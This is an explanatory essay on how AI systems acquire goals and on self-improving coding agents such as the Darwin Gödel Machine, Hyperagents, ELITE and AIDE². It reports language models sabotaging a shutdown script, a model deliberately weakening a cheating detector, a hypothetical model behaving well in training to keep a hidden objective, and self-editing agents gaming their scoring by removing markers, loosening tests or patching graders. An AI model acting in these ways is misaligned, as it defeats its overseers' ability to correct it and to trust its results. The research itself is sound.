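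Brooks's objection also applies to Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues tried to build in as little as possible, but they chose the type of network, gave each square its own word, and generated the training games with a program that knew the rules. Developers of language models choose the architecture, select and filter the text, most of which people wrote, and decide what to reward in later training. In 2025 Sutton questioned whether language models were a clear example of his lesson, because they rely heavily on human knowledge.

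The objection is right that people improve the system. A language model's learning rule is fixed during training, and people design the next model. But they choose a learning method and collect text without having to state what the text means, so nobody had to write a rule about passports and coats. Hanson was right that a system needs a vast amount of knowledge, but wrong to expect that people would have to enter so much of it by hand before a machine could learn by reading.

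### What prediction leaves out

Modelling the world is different from having a goal. When a language model trains on existing text, the next word is already fixed and the model's predictions cannot change what comes later, so training never rewards it for bringing about an outcome.

A language model can still learn a lot about goals, because people with goals wrote the text. Li and colleagues trained a second Othello network on about 110,000 tournament games, in which the players were trying to win. Its predictions depended on many squares that didn't affect whether a move was legal, as a good player's choices would. The network had learned to predict players who wanted to win, although nobody had rewarded it for winning. Similarly, a language model can continue a story about a determined detective, or play the part of an assistant if the prompt calls for one.

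In the 2013 discussion, another participant proposed a way to tell a goal from a habit. In the example, two robots paint everything blue until someone installs a button that makes everything look blue to people. One robot presses the button and stops painting, while the other keeps painting. The first seems to have the goal of making things look blue, because it switches to a better method when one appears.

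Reinforcement learning can produce this kind of flexibility. For a task such as repairing a program, it works roughly as follows:

1. The model reads files, edits code and runs tests until it decides that it has finished.
2. An automatic check, such as a hidden set of tests, scores the result.
3. Training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable.
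4. This repeats over a great many different tasks.

Some habits help with nearly every task, so training strengthens them most consistently. If each method of repair works 30% of the time, a model that notices failure and tries up to three independent methods will succeed about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Nobody has to hand-code this persistence. Checking results, looking for missing information and working around obstacles also make success more likely.

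### When training might produce a system with its own aims

A system can learn to pursue something other than what its trainers rewarded. In a 2022 study using the video game CoinRun, Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It still avoided monsters and pits skilfully, but it had learned a different goal that had earned the same reward in training.

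Evan Hubinger and colleagues had analysed this possibility in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They used "optimiser" in a narrower sense than usual, for a system that searches through possible plans or outputs using an objective represented inside it. If gradient descent produces such a system, they call it a mesa-optimiser. Its objective might differ from the one used in training, much as people pursue aims other than reproduction. They thought that several conditions would make this more likely:

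- The tasks vary so much that a general search works better than a separate rule for each case.
- The system can do a lot of computation while it is running.
- The network is large enough to contain a search procedure, and training can reach one by small steps.
- Training favours simple solutions, and a short search procedure can replace a long list of rules.

A network is less likely to develop its own search if search is already built in, as in AlphaZero, because it has less need to. Hubinger and colleagues also described a worse case, in which the system understands that it is in training, cares about what happens after its weights change, and expects the training to end. It might then behave well to keep its own objective.

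Othello-GPT gives one reason to doubt that gradient descent produces a single search with a single objective. The model appears to combine a representation of the board with simpler late-game rules, and gradient descent may generally produce such mixtures. Such a system could be very capable without having a single overall goal.

In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected to a common argument for expecting hidden aims. According to this argument, training will probably produce an objective the developers didn't intend, because far more of these than intended ones would lead a system to behave well in training. Belrose and Pope pointed out that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should always fail on new data, because far more functions fit the training examples by memorising them than by learning the pattern. In practice networks often generalise well, so counting the possibilities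 is a poor guide to what training finds. The agent in CoinRun did learn an unintended goal, but it did so because the coin never moved, and more varied levels made the problem much less common.

### Experiments on learned goal pursuit

In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research ran the clearest test of Omohundro's prediction that a chess robot would resist being switched off. It gave language models a series of easy mathematics problems and told them that the computer would shut down if a certain message appeared, and that they should allow this. The message appeared before the problems were finished. OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown script in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1, while models from other developers complied every time. When Palisade left out the instruction to allow the shutdown, the OpenAI models resisted more often, and two of the other models also resisted,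 Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3.

Nobody had trained these models to value survival, and finishing the problems was a small goal. This fits Bensinger's view that resistance can follow from a task. But Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind pointed out that the models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. In Palisade's later experiments on more models, some still resisted clear instructions, though the wording and position of the instruction made a large difference. Since a stable drive to survive should not depend so much on wording, it seems more likely that reinforcement learning had given the models a strong habit of completing tasks, which sometimes outweighed an instruction to stop.

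Anthropic reported a stronger form of unintended learning in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at the same point in training it began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked it to help write a program to detect such cheating, it deliberately weakened the program in 12% of attempts.

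Here too, the wording of the training prompt mattered. When it said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated just as much, but its wider bad behaviour fell by 75–90%. The reward was the same either way, so it can't alone explain what the model learned. One interpretation is that cheating against instructions strengthened a general pattern of bad behaviour that the model already knew from text. The researchers had supplied the cheating methods and chosen vulnerable tasks, so the experiment shows how such behaviour can spread but not how often it would arise by itself.

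Other evidence suggests that models pursue goals less consistently than these cases imply. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models on tasks such as building a tower from blocks of unknown height. They measured how well each model did each part of a task, then calculated how well it should do on the whole task if it fully used those abilities. Most models fell short, and prompts that encouraged them to try harder made only a moderate difference. In 2026, agents from leading developers nevertheless acted outside the limits their operators had set, so an agent's methods can matter even when it pursues its goal imperfectly.

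### Modelling came first

Modelling was clearly easier to obtain without hand-coding than goal pursuit was. Language models acquired it by learning to predict existing text, and a single training method covered subjects that Cyc's staff had approached one rule at a time. Training took an enormous amount of data and computing power, and the result may be unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, but decades of entering rules had not produced anything comparable.

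Language models needed a second stage of training to pursue goals persistently, and people had to design its tasks and rewards. Rewarding results has still been easier than writing instructions for every obstacle, at least in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Kruel was right that deciding what to optimise is a large part of the difficulty. But a system trained on a vague or mistaken reward still has goals, contrary to what he seemed to expect. The CoinRun agent competently pursued the wrong goal, and the models in Palisade's experiment sometimes protected their ability to finish a task although nobody had specified self-preservation.

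## From the Gödel machine to coding agents that edit themselves

Language models can read and write programs, including the scaffolds that run them as agents, and this ability has revived an old design for explicit self-modification. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The practical systems named after it test their rewrites rather than prove them worthwhile, so their explicit self-modification is hill-climbing over code.

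### A rewrite that needs a proof

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One acts in the world to earn utility, the quantity its designers want it to maximise. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its starting code, its surroundings and how to calculate utility. Since the axioms cover the machine's own code, "installing this rewrite now would raise utility" is a mathematical statement that the machine can try to prove.

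The Gödel machine's proof searcher looks only for proofs that installing a particular rewrite now has higher expected utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine installs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

This is stricter than requiring a rewrite to be an improvement. Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns one point an hour. Rewrite A takes 10 hours to install, during which the machine earns nothing, and then earns 1.2 points an hour. Installing it gives 1,188 points, compared with 1,000 for never changing. But suppose another 20 hours of searching would turn up rewrite B, which takes just as long to install and earns 1.5 points an hour. Waiting for B gives 1,475 points. Installing A now and B later gives 1,464, because the machine loses time to two installations. If the axioms are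 true, the machine cannot prove that installing A now is better than searching further, so it keeps searching.

By Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that when the machine switches, running the new code is worth more than waiting for any alternative the searcher might find later. The theorem requires that the designers can define utility formally and that the axioms are consistent. For the guarantee to hold in the real world, the axioms must also be true. Under these conditions, the theorem follows almost directly from the rule that the machine never switches without a proof.

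The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) overstate it in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* when they summarise it as showing that such a program will find a globally optimal solution. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. A Gödel machine may therefore have to pass up a good rewrite because it can't prove that the rewrite is good.

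In practice, useful proofs are out of reach because the axioms would have to contain far more than anyone knows. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that uses a language model to write software. A tool for running tests might confuse the model, depending on the model's training and the task, even though the tool seems certain to help. A proof would need axioms sufficient to predict how a network with billions of weights will react to the tool on future tasks. The search would also be very slow. If each line of a proof offers ten choices, there are 10^30 candidate proofs of 30 lines, too many for the machine to search in the time it has.

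### Replacing proof with tests

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the idea was not feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived. Three systems show how the design changed. Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, in 2023. Jenny Zhang then led work on the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) and its extension, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

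| System | What may change | What stays fixed | What selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All of its software | The hardware | A proof that the rewrite beats further searching |
| STOP | The program that improves other programs | The language model, the tasks and the scoring | The average score of the programs it produces |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's prompts, tools and workflow | The language models, the step that suggests edits, the archive rules and the tests | Test scores, adjusted to favour agents with few offspring |
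| Hyperagents | The same, plus the procedure that proposes edits | The language models, the archive rules and the tests | Test scores, adjusted in the same way |

STOP begins with an improver, a short program that takes another program and a way of scoring it. The improver prompts a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is a program too, the researchers could run it on itself. Fu and colleagues note that this produced improvers that use strategies such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, a form of hill-climbing that sometimes accepts a worse step. Both are standard ways to escape local peaks, and the language model's training data probably included descriptions of them.

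With GPT-4, later improvers did better on average than the first one, but with the weaker GPT-3.5, the same loop produced improvers that got worse from round to round. This is probably because most of a weak model's proposals are worse than the code they would replace, so the highest scorer in a batch tends to have scored well by luck. Trial and selection works only if the model proposes good changes often enough for scoring to identify them.

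### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine started with a deliberately simple coding agent. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, which could only display or overwrite a whole file. A run had 80 rounds, each of which went roughly as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
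3. The parent makes the suggested change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, then on more if it does well enough.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + children)

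The first factor rises steeply as an agent's score approaches and passes 50%. The second falls as the agent produces more children that can edit code. Here is an example with three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 11% |

B is the most likely parent although A scores higher, because the system has already tried A several times, and even C could be chosen. The best agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software, had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, so a strict hill-climber would have abandoned its line.

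The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents learned to view part of a file, replace a single passage, make several attempts at a task, and have a model choose the best attempt. These techniques are useful, but people who design coding agents already knew them.

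The SWE-bench figure probably overstates the improvement, because the system chose its agents using the same tasks, and o1 had access to the hidden tests for tasks that a parent agent had failed. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Testing each benchmark's best agent on the other benchmark gives fairer evidence. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, while the best Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

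To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran versions that each lacked one part:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: always edit the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Fixed improver: the first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy: always pick the agent with the highest score | 39.7% | 30.0% |
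| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The fixed improver produced more than half of the gain on both benchmarks, so most of the progress didn't require the improver itself to get better. Letting the agents edit themselves added about ten points. The archive mattered more, since there was almost no progress without it.

There is also some direct evidence that the improver got better. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every edit. But this was not a swap test, because by then the two runs were editing different agents.

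One SWE-bench run of the full system took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, while the runs with a fixed improver or no archive cost about $10,000 each. All of them ran for 80 rounds, so the comparison doesn't show which would do best on an equal budget. But the fixed improver's gains tapered off quickly, which suggests that extra rounds would not have closed the whole gap.

### Is skill at coding the same as skill at self-improvement?

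The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the explicit assumption that agents that get better at coding tests should also get better at editing themselves, because they edit themselves by writing code. If this is true, one score can measure both how well an agent codes and how well it improves itself.

Coding and self-improvement are overlapping but different skills. A coding test gives an agent a problem to solve, but to improve itself, the agent must also work out which part of its own design is holding it back. The Darwin Gödel Machine leaves most of that work to o1, with fixed instructions. A high score may also be a poor guide to which agent will have good descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the performance of its whole line of descendants.

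The assumption fails outside coding, because an agent that writes better poems has not become better at editing its own software. Hyperagents therefore combine two parts in one program, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the program. The meta agent has access to its own code and all earlier results, and it may rewrite any part of the program, including itself. Later versions can then inherit a better way of proposing edits, even if the task has nothing to do with coding.

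Zhang and colleagues tried this on two tasks at once. The first was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The second was to write reward functions, which tell a simulated four-legged robot what to learn. During the search, the reward functions had to make the robot walk forward, but the final test was to get its body as high as possible. These are median scores on held-out tests over five runs:

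| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 looks more dramatic than it is, because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. Tossing a coin would have scored about 0.5, and an earlier reviewing agent written by people scored 0.630. Hyperagents did not beat the hand-adapted version by a statistically significant margin, but nobody had to adapt them by hand. On the robot task, they nearly always found rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted version often found rewards that only made it stand tall.

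Hyperagents' score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Removing the dependence on coding skill therefore did little to reduce the improvement in coding.

The researchers then tested whether the improver had learned something general. They took programs that had evolved on papers and robots, and gave them a new task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. The meta agent stayed fixed and had 50 rounds to produce a better task agent. By swapping the two parts separately, they could see which one mattered:

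| Meta agent | Task agent | Median gain on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.000 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.100 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.620 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 |

Comparing the first and third rows is in effect a swap test, and the evolved improver did much better. This is stronger evidence than the Darwin Gödel Machine gives that the improver itself got better, and the result held on a subject that wasn't used to evolve the improver. But the original improver was deliberately basic, and the original task agent again failed at first because it used the wrong format. Much of the evolved improver's advantage may have come from reliably noticing and fixing this error.

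The evolved meta agents kept a memory that the original design lacked, with records of which changes had helped and notes for later rounds. In one note, a meta agent wrote that an earlier correction had gone too far, so that the agent reviewing papers now accepted 94% of them. The meta agent planned a stricter set of rules.

The gains did not clearly compound. When the researchers let the improvers keep changing for 200 rounds, those that started from scratch nearly caught up with those that started from the evolved version, scoring 0.610 on the grading task compared with 0.640. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

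### Judging an edit by reading it

Most of the cost of these loops comes from testing. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (SIFT), a full test of one new agent on 50 Polyglot tasks cost about $6, while asking a language model which of two agents looked better cost about four cents. SIFT compares each new agent with up to ten of the best existing ones. The judging model receives the agents' code but not their test results.

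A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into a ranking. It gives each agent a strength, and assumes that agent i beats agent j with this probability:

P(i beats j) = strength of i / (strength of i + strength of j)

An agent of strength 3 should therefore beat one of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. SIFT uses the ranking to decide which agents to edit next and which to test first, so it can keep editing promising agents before their test results arrive. It still relies on tests to confirm the improvements.

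With OpenAI's o3-mini as the coding model and GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, as the judge, SIFT scored 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark within 30 rounds. It scored 31.6% with the weaker GPT-5-mini as judge and 29.8% without a judge. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the stronger model's knowledge of what makes a good agent, so this is less clearly a case of a system improving itself.

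A second experiment shows why reading the code can help. Fu and colleagues ran the search on TerminalBench, a benchmark of long tasks in a computer terminal, with 50 tasks to guide the search. They then tested selected agents three times on all 89 tasks:

| Agent | Tasks solved during the search | Average on the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 of 50 | 29.2% |
| Highest scorer in a search without a judge | 19 of 50 | 29.2% |
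| Highest scorer in a search with a judge | 19 of 50 | 28.1% |
| The judge's first choice | 18 of 50 | 36.7% |

The two highest scorers were no better than the starting agent, so their extra five tasks were apparently luck. In the search with a judge, the highest scorer's main new feature was a way to check its own work, but it was switched off by default. The judge flagged this problem from the code alone. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there was only one search of each kind. Still, the example shows how an edit that does nothing can be rewarded when scores are noisy.

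Ren, Rong and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, took this further in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) by removing task scores from the loop. In each round of their system, ELITE, a language model studies the current agent, proposes seven improvements, and adds each one to a separate copy of that agent. It then reads the seven resulting programs, works out which changes are compatible, and writes one new agent that combines them. Automatic checks confirm that the new agent runs and can use its tools, but they don't test whether it is better at coding.

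Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the two systems that select by test scores, using the same starting agent and the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other two used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their searches. ELITE never saw its results on those tasks. These are averages over three runs:

| | 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
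| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE without the automatic checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

The two score-based systems improved by more than 26 points on the 60 tasks that guided their searches, but hardly improved on the other benchmarks. Selecting by score had apparently overfitted the agents to those tasks. ELITE did nearly as well on the same tasks and better on the other benchmarks, and it took about 5 hours, compared with 43 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

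Part of ELITE's gain may have been easy to get. Ren and colleagues later tested the seven separate agents from the first successful round of one run, and six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, up from 60.0%. If six different edits help that much, the starting agent probably had an obvious weakness. The seventh agent scored only 3.3%, although it had passed the automatic checks.

Selecting agents by score still helped on the tasks being scored. When Ren and colleagues tested all seven agents in each round and kept the best, the final agent reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro. However, this was a single run, and the agent's average over the three benchmarks was slightly lower than ELITE's.

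SIFT and ELITE bring some understanding back into the choice of edits. ELITE is closer to Yudkowsky's idea of a seed AI than the Darwin Gödel Machine because it keeps changes based on their intended effect rather than their score. But a language model's assessment of a program is far from a proof. In the run that Ren and colleagues followed closely, two of the five accepted updates made the agent worse.

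### Reward hacking

These loops can raise a score by changing how it is measured. One experiment used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. The scoring program detected these false claims using hidden markers in the agent's records. After only two edits, one agent got a perfect score without solving the problem, because it had removed the markers despite instructions to leave them alone. Zhang and colleagues found that this happened more often when the agents could see the checking code.

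In SIFT's runs, the model that suggested improvements sometimes proposed loosening the tests, for example by allowing more time or more retries. The researchers blocked these edits by limiting which files the agents could change. EURISKO also needed an area that it could not edit, after one of its heuristics began to be credited with discoveries that others had made.

Reward hacking can become less frequent as an agent improves itself. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the rate of reward hacking on a separate set of tasks fell from 55% to 32% over a run. In all these systems, the best protection against reward hacking is a part that the agent can't edit, so unlike a Gödel machine, none of them can rewrite itself completely.

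Jeff Clune, who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, has warned that open-ended searches like these carry special risks because they are creative and can surprise people. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says he continues because he thinks self-improving AI is inevitable and its benefits will probably outweigh its dangers. He has co-founded a company to develop it.

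### The language model never changes

STOP and its successors change only the scaffold. The language model's weights stay the same, and so does its ability to understand a problem or think of a good edit. Its general model of the world came from earlier training, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether self-editing could produce one.

A better scaffold can still greatly improve the same model's performance. For example, it can have the model attempt a problem several times and use a test to pick a success. But if the model succeeds only one time in a million, a few more attempts make almost no difference. Tools extend what a model can do, because it can write a program to do what it can't do alone, but it still has to come up with the program and write it correctly.

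In the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot experiment, switching models raised the score about as much as self-editing did. With o3-mini solving the tasks, 80 rounds of self-editing raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The unedited starting agent scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the evolved scaffold added only 1.3 points to that. The scaffold mattered far more on SWE-bench, where the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped only the evolved agent. The starting agent did no better with it, at 19.0%, but the evolved agent reached 59.5%.

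The frozen model also limits the improver, which can leave itself notes and tools but doesn't get better at coming up with ideas, so it is likely to run out of improvements. ELITE's progress fits this pattern: in the run that Ren and colleagues followed, the first accepted update raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added five points.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite the training code and produce a new model, but did not try this because of the cost. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small part of the idea by having agents choose the training data for much smaller language models over five rounds, in five subjects such as mathematics and medicine. The agents' own weights still didn't change. The best of the three agent systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, raised held-out scores by an average of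 2.3 points, while the other two changed them by +0.6 and −0.3. In seven of nine combinations of agent and model, the highest score during the run came before the last round.

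## AIDE², a research agent tested as its own improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine used coding tests to pick out agents that would be good at improving themselves. AIDE², a system from Weco AI, instead scores agents on AI research tasks, which are closer to the work of improving an AI system. Weco announced it on 14 July 2026, according to Noqta's blog post *AIDE²* (2026), and published a full paper in September. Srikanth and colleagues also ran a swap test on one of the evolved agents, which few projects of this kind attempt.

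### An agent that rewrites an agent

In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code, a score to raise and a fixed budget that covers both its language model and the cost of running the code. It drafts new solutions, debugs the ones that crash and refines the ones that work, then submits one solution of its own choosing. In the outer loop, another agent does the same to the research agent's own code. Each step of the outer loop goes roughly as follows:

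1. The outer agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and proposes a rewrite of the best one so far.
2. The rewritten agent works through a fixed set of tasks. While it works, it sees only a public score.
3. The system scores the submitted solutions on hidden data and averages the results into a single grade.
4. If the grade beats the best so far, the next step edits the rewritten agent. Otherwise the next step edits the same agent as before.

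The tasks come from three families: training machine-learning models, writing methods for hard optimisation puzzles, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. The third family is a small version of what the outer loop does. Every agent has the same budget, so none can get a better grade by using more resources.

The hidden scores prevent an agent from raising its grade by overfitting to the public score. About a quarter of the working rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the best agent on the public score, so the hidden scores made a difference in practice. But the outer agent can see the grades, and the system keeps the agent with the highest grade out of up to 100, so that grade is not a held-out test of the final agent.

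The improver, the agent that rewrote the research agents, did not change during the main run. It was Weco's production agent, which the company's engineers had developed over two years, running on Claude Opus 4.7. The research agents it rewrote ran on a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, and descended from a simplified version of an older Weco agent called AIDE. The main run could therefore produce a better research agent, but it could not show that the improver had got better.

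### The eight-day run

Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's human-built agent on the same tasks. In two other complete runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

Many of the rejected proposals were standard ideas. One kept separate populations of solutions that occasionally exchanged members, and scored 0.021 below the best agent at the time. Another had a language model compare solutions in pairs, and scored 0.090 below. The system never kept a proposal to combine several answers by majority vote. The outer agent explained in its notes that the extra model calls used money that could have paid for more search.

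Some rejected proposals fell short by only 0.004 to 0.007, which Srikanth and colleagues consider within the noise. Accepted rewrites gained about 0.011 on average, so some of them may also have been accepted by chance.

### What the final agent does differently

The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution. On one puzzle, nearly everything it tried descended from a single draft. The final agent, from step 85, instead labels each solution with one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite", and usually chooses between them with a rule called UCB1. In its standard form, UCB1 gives each strategy this score:

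score = average result + √(2 ln n / N)

N is the number of times the agent has tried that strategy, and n is the total number of tries across all strategies. After 40 tries, a strategy with 20 tries gets a bonus of 0.61 and one with 4 tries gets 1.36. As in AlphaZero's search, the bonus keeps the agent from ignoring options it has rarely tried. Every five steps, the agent also takes its best solution and tries to improve it with a different strategy. This can get it past a local peak without discarding a good solution.

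The second major change was to the agent's memory. The starting agent put the full history of its attempts into every prompt, so its prompts kept growing. The final agent used a short summary instead. If at least 15% of its solutions had bugs, it also added up to three recurring error messages to the prompt. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically about 7 times shorter on one benchmark and 40 to 50 times shorter on three others. Shorter prompts cost less, so the agent can do more search when its budget is in dollars.

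The final agent also reminds its language model that the score will come from hidden data. It also penalises solutions whose scores are unusually far from those of other top candidates, to avoid lucky results, but this has no effect because the penalty never changes their order. Srikanth and colleagues say that the evolved agents are complex and that they don't know which parts help.

The agent added a patch to stop the hidden scoring program for one task from crashing on every test case when a single case failed. The patch fixed a real fault, but an agent that can alter its own scoring could also do so to cheat. Chen and colleagues classify this as a compromised audit. The patch may also have raised the grade without making the agent a better researcher.

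These changes are useful but not very surprising. UCB1 dates from 2002, and people who build agents already have to deal with stalled searches and overlong prompts.

### Benchmarks that played no part in selection

Srikanth and colleagues tested four agents on four outside benchmarks. ALE-Bench consists of optimisation puzzles from programming contests, MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench of research tasks in existing codebases. These resemble the tasks used for selection, but don't overlap with them. In the fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, the agents had to improve the physics code of a weather-forecasting model, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. Higher scores are better, and the figures after ± are standard errors:

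| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Both evolved agents beat the starting agent on every benchmark. Most of the improvement came by step 47, and later rewrites clearly helped only on ALE-Bench.

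The comparison with the human-built agent is less one-sided. The final agent was clearly better on ALE-Bench, but the two nearly tied on FML-Bench, and the gap on MLE-Bench is about the size of its standard error. On the weather task, each evolved agent found nearly the same good solution in all three of its runs, while the human-built agent found a comparable one at most once. That is promising for an unfamiliar field, but it is only one task. The human-built agent also did no better than the starting agent on ALE-Bench, so beating it there is weak evidence that the final agent outdid two years of engineering.

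The starting agent stopped working when its prompt became too long for the model, which cut short five of its 54 runs on FML-Bench. Fixing this obvious weakness accounts for part of the improvement. The savings from shorter prompts can't explain all of it, because FML-Bench limited the number of search steps, not the cost, and the final agent still scored about a third higher than the starting agent.

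The new scaffold also improved results with other language models. With a larger budget on ALE-Bench, the final agent scored 1858 with Gemini 3 Flash, more than the starting agent's 1796 with the much stronger Claude Fable 5. On MLE-Bench the improvements were smaller, and with Fable 5 the new scaffold made no clear difference.

### A fall in reward hacking

The system never selected agents for honesty, but the evolved agents cheated less on a separate set of tasks. These tasks were to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out a neural network operation on a graphics chip. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. Srikanth and colleagues then put the kernels into programs that train three kinds of network, giving 38 combinations of kernel and network.

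They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast by itself, but then crashed during training or kept less than half of its speed-up:

| Agent | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| Step 47 | 39% |
| Step 85 | 32% |
| Human-built agent | 39% |

The seven-point gap between the final agent and the human-built one is about three of the 38 combinations, so it could easily be chance. The fall from 55% to 32% is larger, about nine combinations. Selecting by hidden scores may have favoured agents that don't rely on tricks, and the reminder about hidden data may also have helped. Srikanth and colleagues did not test which rewrites were responsible. The rate would also fall if an agent produced fewer kernels that ran fast by themselves.

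### The ignition test

Improvements could compound only if an evolved agent were better at rewriting agents than the agent that produced it. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by swapping the agent that did the rewriting, which they call an "ignition test". Every run started with the step-47 agent as the one to improve. The step-47 agent also did the rewriting in one arm, and the human-built agent did it in the other. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps.

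| Agent doing the rewriting | Average final grade | Steps before the average levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Step 47 | 0.780 | About 20 |
| Human-built agent | 0.782 | About 40 |

The final grades are almost identical, but this doesn't show that the two agents are equally good improvers. If final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two averages of three runs would have a standard error of about 0.008. With so few runs, the 95% interval would extend about 0.023 either side of the observed difference of 0.002. The evolved agent might therefore be better or worse by 0.02, about twice the gain from a typical accepted rewrite in the main run.

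With the same variation, an experiment would need about 16 runs per arm to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01. Each run would take about four days at the main run's pace. Srikanth and colleagues call their result inconclusive and say that a decisive test would cost too much. They didn't test the final agents from these runs on outside benchmarks.

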